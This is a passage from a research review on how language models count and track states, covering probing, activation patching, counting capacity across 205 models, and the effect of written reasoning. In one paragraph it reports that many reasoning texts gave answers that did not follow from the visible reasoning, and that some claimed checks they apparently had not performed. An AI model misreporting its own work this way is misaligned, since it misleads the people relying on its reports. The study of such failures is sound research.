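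They conclude that models often compute the correct answer and then suppress it. This claim needs a comparison with chance, because there are only three possible answers. If the leading number changes several times between layers, the correct one will often lead at some point even in a model that answers at random. The probes may also be adding up information about letters that the models never combine.

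### Suppression or a weak signal

In all three studies, the wrong answer forms late in the network, but the explanations differ. Datta and colleagues describe components that suppress correct answers in all the model families they tested. Venkatesh describes an MLP that responds to one text format and pushes the output towards a fixed number. Ait Hou and colleagues argue that the failure differs between models, even when the errors look the same.

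Their repair experiments support the last view. If all models shared a component that suppresses counts, the edit that helped Qwen should have helped Gemma more than it did. The researchers also expected the edit to do little for a Mistral model, but it repaired 28% of that model's errors, so they could not predict which models it would help.

The wrong answers, though, cluster on a few numbers: even ones in Qwen, 8 and 14 in the small Llama models, and 1 for letters. A model may have only an approximate count and a learned bias toward certain numbers. When the count is too vague to distinguish 11 from 12, the bias would determine the answer. The late layers would then appear to suppress the correct answer, although they had never received a precise count. This explanation would also fit the repairs, which correct some answers and break others, because weakening the bias helps only when it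 favours a wrong answer.

Whether it is right depends on how precise the count is before the late layers. The high probe accuracy may not mean that the count is very precise, because on many of these lists a probe could get the right number without reading a count.

### Count or length

When every item is the same word, each additional item lengthens the prompt by the same number of tokens, so a probe at the final position could predict the count from prompt length. This could explain why Venkatesh's probes worked from the first layer onwards, which seems early for counting. Ait Hou and colleagues used lists of common English words for their probes. Most of these words are probably single tokens, so prompt length would be a good guide to the number of items there too. Prompt length would not directly give the number of letters in a word.

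Dai and Fan separated the count from the total length by mixing the items to be counted with other items and varying the two independently. Probes could still recover both, along nearly separate directions. But the probe for the count was exactly right in only 19 to 29% of cases, and within one in 43 to 86%. The models gave the exact count in 10 to 48% of cases. For three of the six models, the probe was exact more often than the model, by 3 to 16 percentage points, and for the other three it was exact less often.

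A model that miscounts one type of item in a mixed list, such as the fruits in a list of fruits and animals, may hold an approximate count, but there is little evidence that it holds the exact one.

Probes can also fail on counts outside the range of their training data. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it predicted about 10 every time and was never right. A probe trained on all lengths except one identified the omitted length over 70% of the time for lists of 11 to 14 words, so the information was present even though the first probe could not extrapolate to it.

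This weakens Dai and Fan's conclusion that the count collapses in the later layers. They trained probes on lists that a model could count reliably and applied them to slightly longer ones. In the earliest layer tested, the predicted count still rose with the true count, though more slowly. In the last layer of all six models, it fell as the true count rose. Some of this apparent collapse could be the same failure of a probe to extend beyond its training range, although that would explain a flat prediction better than a falling one.

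### Counting down to a goal

Models also use a kind of count while writing. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Nearly all its sentences had the right length when the requested length was ten words or fewer.

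To find where the model holds the goal, they used pairs of requests that differed only in the number of words. They copied the activation at "-word", the token after the number, from the request for a shorter sentence into the request for a longer one. The last word of the sentence then received a much higher score at the point where the shorter sentence would end. The effect began when they copied at about layer 4 and almost disappeared after layer 18, so the model must read the goal from this token by layer 18.

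Three attention heads in layer 18 read from "-word" while the model writes. One has its largest outputs early in the sentence, one responds from the middle onward, and one is strongest near the end. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its goal, whatever the goal is, so later layers could use it to determine how much of the sentence is left. The heads seem to do this by comparing the current position with the goal. Across a range of positions and goals, the match between the two is closest when they are equal.

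A model can also infer the goal from examples instead of instructions. In another experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of the same length, and the model predicted that a third would match them. Dunefsky and colleagues took the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings in a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters, and copied them into a prompt with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length.

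Here the model infers a number from examples and holds it at particular tokens, and that number can be used in another prompt. The activations that the heads read at these marks also resemble those at "-word", and lengths in one kind of prompt are closely proportional to lengths in the other. A similar arrangement was found earlier in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to place line breaks.

A model can store a goal at one or two tokens because the goal stays the same while the model writes. Progress changes with every token, and attention heads have to compare it with the goal each time. A fruit count has no fixed target, so the model needs the current total, which depends on which items were fruits.

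### A total at the end, a count along the list

A probe can read the count from the final position alone, yet a model needs the activations of several items to continue counting. These findings are compatible because the two experiments test different uses of the count. At the final position, the model needs a total for its answer, and it can collect one from any number of earlier positions. New items come before the final position and can't attend to it, so the model has to continue the count from the items before them.

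The permutation models showed the same separation. Under the associative algorithm, the last position ends up with the complete state, but the next position combines earlier partial results instead of reading it. Counting may work similarly, although none of the experiments on pretrained models identifies the algorithm. For example, if new items average over recent ones, one changed item would make little difference, but eight changed items could dominate the average. That would fit the results for gpt-oss-20b even if the count is not divided into parts.

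Even at one position, the information a probe reads may differ from what the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a small transformer trained to count shapes in images. This model gives its answer from a separate summary token, and all positions can attend to each other. The researchers copied the activation of a shape in an image with two shapes to the same shape in an image where it was alone. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although a probe could read the count only poorly from these tokens.

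In the last layers, by contrast, the probe read the count from the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer changed the answer. At the summary token, the count was readable from the middle layers onwards, but copying that token changed the answer only in the last few layers. A count can therefore be readable before the model uses it and after the model has stopped using it. This could explain why the count was so readable at the final position in the early layers of Dai and Fan's models, even though changes there had no effect.

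### Why the counting rule remains untested

None of these experiments tests whether a model condenses the rule for counting into a local task representation. In each patching experiment, both prompts set the same kind of task, so the copied activations had to supply only a number. When Dai and Fan or Hasani and colleagues copied a count between lists, the model still had its instructions to count. When Dunefsky and colleagues copied a goal, both prompts contained either a request for a sentence of a certain length or strings of equal length. A task vector for counting fruits has to supply the rule when nothing else in the model's input calls for counting.

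The probes don't test this either, because they predict a number, not the task it belongs to. A probe could correctly predict "two" at the final colon whether the model is counting fruits or giving a fruit's position.

Some of the results may help explain why the counting vectors failed in Gemma. Hasani and colleagues found that models count well when the question comes after the list, so models can learn the rule after reading the items. But a written question passes through every layer, and its tokens can attend to the list from the first layer. Li, Campbell and colleagues usually inserted their vector about halfway through the layers of the largest Gemma model. The vector may therefore have failed more because it skipped the earlier layers than because it came after the list.

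The item-shifting results also fit the earlier suggestion that a vector from the last colon only makes the model output a count it already holds at the items. To test this, researchers could run the model on "lime, pear, bunny" after several solved examples of counting fruits and save the activations at the three items. They would then copy these activations into a prompt without examples and insert the usual task vector, with its dummy query, at the last colon. If the model now answered "two" where the vector alone had failed, the items' activations would have supplied what was missing. Because those activations might also carry the rule, the test would need a control that copies them without inserting the vector. If the model still answered "two", the vector would be unnecessary.

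## How far tracking goes, with and without written reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, the models had to answer immediately. Many current models can write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and read it back before they answer. A model could use this text to record a count or an object's location. Whether this lets the model track a state for longer depends on the task, and counting identical items is surprisingly hard.

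### Measuring a counting capacity

Dai and Fan measured how far models can count by giving them the same lists of identical letters as in their probing experiments, such as "a, a, a", and telling them to reply with a single number. They tested each length once, starting from one letter, and marked an answer correct only if it was exact. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not.

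The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of this, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead fit two success rates to the whole record: p_1 for lengths up to a cut k, which must be above one half, and p_2 for greater lengths, which must be below it. If the model gives c_1 right answers up to the cut and c_2 beyond it, out of n lengths in total, the log-likelihood of the record is

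ℓ(k) = c_1 ln p_1 + (k - c_1) ln(1 - p_1) + c_2 ln p_2 + (n - k - c_2) ln(1 - p_2),

where p_1 = c_1/k and p_2 = c_2/(n - k). The capacity is the cut with the highest value.

Suppose a model is tested on lists of 1 to 12 letters and is wrong at lengths 4 and 9 to 12. The table compares some of the possible cutoffs.

| Cut after length | Right up to the cut | Right beyond the cut | Log-likelihood |
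|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 | -6.18 |
| 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 5 | -5.37 |
| 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 | -3.01 |
| 9 | 7 of 9 | 0 of 3 | -4.77 |
| no cut | 7 of 12 | | -8.15 |

The capacity is 8, and the fit treats the error at length 4 as an isolated slip. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so Dai and Fan accept a cut only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than ln n. Here the improvement is 5.14, which exceeds ln 12 (2.48). If no cut meets this threshold, they report a lower bound instead of a capacity.

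A model cannot easily get a high capacity by guessing, because it would need exact answers at more than half of the lengths up to the cut. But five repeated scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave capacities between 290 and 394, so a difference of 20 or 30% between two models is weak evidence that one can track further than the other.

### Results for 205 models

Dai and Fan tested 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually miscounted, at a median of 50 letters and at most 627. The failure is abrupt, and in the models they scanned repeatedly, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a span about one tenth as long as the model's limit.

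Newer models do only slightly better. The median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those from 2026, although the 2023 figure comes from just four models. Over the same period, the median amount of text the models could accept grew about 80-fold. Some capacities fell between versions. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622, while Opus 4.8 reached 109 and Opus 5 reached 132. The study does not include Claude Opus 5.5 or any GPT-6 model.

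Some wrong answers are round numbers that a model gives for many different lengths, and others miss the true count by a constant amount. Beyond its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave answers exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. It made the same error when it had to write the number in words or as separate digits, so the problem is not in how it writes the final answer. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit of the count, it was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479. The model apparently dropped 100 while keeping the rest of the count, possibly in the reasoning text it writes before answering.

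Capacity also depends on the symbols and separators in the list. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), while Gemini 3.7 Flash could count about 350 with either. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between combinations accounted for 6%. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%. Capacity is therefore a fairly stable property of a model when the models being compared differ a lot, but it does not measure a general counter that works equally well on any symbol.

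### The same models with reasoning on and off

Dai and Fan compared the same weights with reasoning on and off in 77 models. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. Half of the models had changes between a loss of 3 letters and a gain of 7. The table shows some of the results, including a few of the largest changes.

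| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |

"At least" means that the model used all 8,192 of its allowed output tokens before the researchers could find its limit. This happened with 16 of the 77 models. Dai and Fan repeated those measurements with four times as many tokens, which raised the median change over all 77 models from zero to one letter. Gemma 4 26B still ran out of tokens on lists of just over 40 letters, so its loss comes largely from failing to finish.

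The reasoning texts suggest why the extra tokens help so little. Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify 697 texts that led to wrong answers. In 434, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In some texts, the model only described a method of counting, and in others it gave a number first and then wrote that it had checked it. In 247 texts, the model wrote out its own copy of the list, or a numbered series, and reported where that ended; one series went up to 1,000. These texts are imperfect evidence of what the models compute, because some companies show only a summary of the reasoning.

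### Why writing should help with some tasks

Reasoning helps models track moving objects much more than it helps them count. Dai and Fan tested 13 models on swaps among four objects, with reasoning on and off. Twelve could follow longer series of swaps with reasoning on, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. The counting capacity of the same models grew by a factor of only 1.07.

Dai and Fan attribute the difference to whether a model can match a written value to a recognisable place in the text. Suppose a model is counting the fruits in "lime, pear, fig" and has written "pear: 2". It can find "pear" in the list, move on to the next word and write "fig: 3". If the list is "a, a, a" and the model has written "a: 2", the note does not show which "a" it refers to, so the model has to keep its place in some other way. A sentence describing a swap usually provides a recognisable place, as "pear"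 does.

Three models also did long tasks whose steps are easy to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 5 followed 299 links in a chain of words that each point to another, although it could count only 89 letters. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a counting capacity of 115, was still 97% accurate after 320 steps through a table of states. The result for Gemini 3.7 Flash supports the argument less, because it lost track of a running total after 276 updates, which is below its counting capacity of 352.

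The explanation is plausible, but some other results don't fit it well. DeepSeek V3.2 could count only 12 identical letters without reasoning and at least 70 with it, so writing can help even when the items all look alike. Claude Sonnet 5 could copy a list of 448 identical letters exactly, five times as many as it could count. It must have some way to keep its place while copying, and in principle it could number the letters as it goes. Perhaps adding numbers disturbs the copying, or the models don't use this method reliably. Dai and Fan did not test an instruction to number every letter, so their results show how well models count without that instruction and don't establish the limit of written counting.

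### Written steps that improve counting

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* reports that reasoning improves counting. Models had to count between 1 and 20 short records, each giving a city and a score, hidden in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. The paper compares reasoning with direct answers in 12 pairs, most of which used the same model for both. Reasoning raised average accuracy across all counts and passage lengths by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the pair.

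The two studies seem to disagree, but they tested quite different things.

| | Dai and Fan | *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* |
|---|---|---|
| Items | identical letters | records about different cities |
| Number of items | from 1 up to several hundred | 1 to 20 |
| Other text | almost none | a long passage |
| Measure | longest list that the model mostly counts correctly | share of correct answers |
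| Effect of reasoning | median change of zero | gain of 28 to 63 points |

Without reasoning, the median accuracy on passages of 1,000 tokens fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Yet most of Dai and Fan's models can count twenty identical letters without reasoning, and even Qwen3 8B, which both studies include, can count 25. Counting records therefore becomes hard at much smaller numbers than counting letters, probably because the model must also find the records in a long passage. Writing them down one at a time makes the search easier.

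The choice of models does not explain the disagreement, because Gemma 4 26B produced both results. When five records were hidden in 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised its accuracy from 43% to 93%. When counting identical letters, it stalled at about 40 with reasoning but reached 83 without it. The studies also used different prompts, and Dai and Fan's strict instruction to return a single number may have discouraged some models from counting carefully.

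These results fit Dai and Fan's explanation, because a city name marks a place the model can return to. But the number of items and the amount of other text also differ, and either could contribute to the results. A direct test would compare the same model, with reasoning on and off, on lists of equal length whose items are either all identical or all different.

A further experiment suggests that the items need not differ from one another. The researchers trained two small transformers to count three chosen letters in jumbled passages of 256 characters. The one that answered directly reached 21% accuracy, while the one that first wrote out each matching letter, without numbering it, reached 95%. A chosen letter could occur several times, so the written list could repeat letters. The surrounding characters may have been enough to mark the model's place. However, these models learned the method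 in training, so a pretrained model may not do the same.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani et al., 2026) examines how models add up partial counts when the input is explicitly divided into parts. These divisions would mark recognisable places even in a list of identical items, so a model could count a short part, write down the result and go on to the next without exceeding its counting capacity.

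Reasoning on the hidden records still has a limit. If a model misses each record with probability γ, the chance of finding all N is about

(1 - γ)^N.

With γ = 0.02, a model would count 5 records correctly about 90% of the time and 20 records about 67% of the time. Reported accuracy with reasoning also fell when a passage was long and contained many records. The formula predicts this drop if records are easier to miss in longer texts.

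### Long tasks with written states

A model that writes down every state can still go wrong over many steps. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, tested CWM, a model trained to simulate Python programs. CWM writes out the next line of a program, then the value of every variable after that line, and continues in this way to the end. The test programs rearranged the values of five variables between 8 and 128 times, with lines such as

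a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d.

CWM's accuracy collapsed on programs with more than 64 rearrangements. It usually applied the lines correctly, but at some point it wrote a line that was not the next one in the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM gave the right final values in 90% of programs with 128 rearrangements. If errors were equally likely at every step, CWM would make fewer than one per 1,000 steps.

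CWM was very good at carrying out each update, so the difficulty was again in finding the next one. The lines in these programs all rearrange the same five variables, so they look alike and are easy to confuse, though the problem is milder than with identical letters.

Rahmani tested only one other model, GPT-5, which also lost accuracy on longer programs. GPT-5 had to return only the final values, while CWM wrote out every state, so comparing the two does not show how much writing out the states helps. StateBench, which covers more models, also found that accuracy on swaps falls to chance on long inputs.

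Written states also have to be in a form that the model handles well. When Rahmani tested CWM on five simple functions applied in a row, it made no errors on numbers, lists and several other types of data, but it answered correctly for only 25% of strings. The same characters can form different tokens depending on their neighbours, so a small change to a string can change many of its tokens. Writing out every state also takes many tokens, and for some ordinary programs the written states exceeded the 8,000 tokens that CWM could use.

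Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a much shorter limit in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They gave twelve models puzzles in which a series of moves has to turn one arrangement of objects into another. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of moves that solves it. The models solved more than half of the puzzles only up to a depth of between 19 and 31, depending on the model. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30.

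Guo and colleagues propose that errors become more likely as the reasoning gets longer. In their model, the probability of an error at step i, if all earlier steps were correct, is

ε(i) = ε_0 + ci,

where c is a small constant. The probability of m correct steps in a row is then at most

exp(-mε_0 - cm(m + 1)/2).

With their values for GPT-4o, ε_0 = 0.02 and c = 0.001, this formula gives 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30. A constant error rate of 0.02 would give 55% for 30 steps. The close match is not independent evidence for the theory, because they fitted the formula to the same curve. They suggest that attention becomes less focused as the text grows, but the change they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that the formula requires.

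The puzzles also test search, because the model has to choose the moves. A model that tracks the objects perfectly can still fail to solve a puzzle. Models that could run programs solved 76 to 94% of the puzzles, compared with 17 to 42% for written reasoning alone, but this gap is hard to interpret because a program can search for a solution as well as track the objects. GPT-5.6 Terra's result of 320 steps, in a task that specified every update, suggests that current models can track a state for much longer than 31 steps when they don't have to search.

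### Counting and longer work

Dai and Fan suggest that counting measures how well a model keeps track of a value that changes at every step and that no single part of the text records. They suggest that models also need this ability for long tasks. As evidence, they compared counting capacity with the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Across 24 models, the correlation between counting capacity and time horizon was 0.74 after controlling for general ability.

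This correlation came from a screen of 66 benchmarks and remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It is unclear whether counting capacity predicts the time horizon better than a general measure of ability does alone. The study does not show that better counting causes better performance on long tasks. Agents usually keep written notes, so it is not obvious why they would depend on a count of identical letters.

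### Where the state is when a model writes

Once a model has written a state into its text, it can read that state from the first layer onwards at every later token, so the number of layers no longer limits how many updates it can make. No single activation then has to hold the result of the whole computation, as long as the model can find the right written state and the next update.

The study of hidden records tested whether models use what they write. After the model had listed the records it found, the researchers erased the activations at the original records in the passage. Accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen3 8B and 70% in Gemma 4 E4B. When they erased the activations at the written list, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. By that point, the models were reading the answer from their own text.

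Later steps depend on the model's activations as well as the written words. In another experiment, the models listed the records without numbering them, and the researchers copied the activations at one item over those at the previous item. If the model relied on the activations rather than the words, it would skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers instead copied an item's own activations back, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so twice. After nearly all of the skips caused by copying from the next item, the model continued correctly from the new place.

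Copying activations from a few tokens at one layer was therefore enough to change the model's place in the list. This is closer to a condensed state than the running counts in direct answers, where researchers had to copy several items across many layers. But the copied activations also contain information about the city, so the model may have located the record after that city without using a count. As in the earlier patching experiments, the prompt supplied the rule.

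Written reasoning may also sharpen a rough count that the model already has. The activations in Qwen3 8B suggest a smaller difference than the hypothesis described in *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which is that reasoning forms a count that direct answers lack. With ten records in the passage, a simple classifier identified a record's place in the order from the activation at that record 46% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. From the activations at the items of the written list, it succeeded 98% of the time.

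The counting vectors that failed in Gemma might work better if the model could write out its count. A researcher could take a vector from examples that spell out each step, such as "lime: 1, newt: 1, bunny: 1", and let the patched model write its own steps for a new list. The vector would only have to start the procedure, and the model could then use its first written step as an example for the rest. Success would show that the vector can select a written method of counting, but not that it can make the model count without writing.

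Reasoning can also keep an inserted state from affecting the final answer, even if the model would have used that state to answer directly. When Dai and Fan changed the object locations held in Gemma 4 26B's activations, its direct answers often changed. With reasoning on, the model went back to the original description of the swaps and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.
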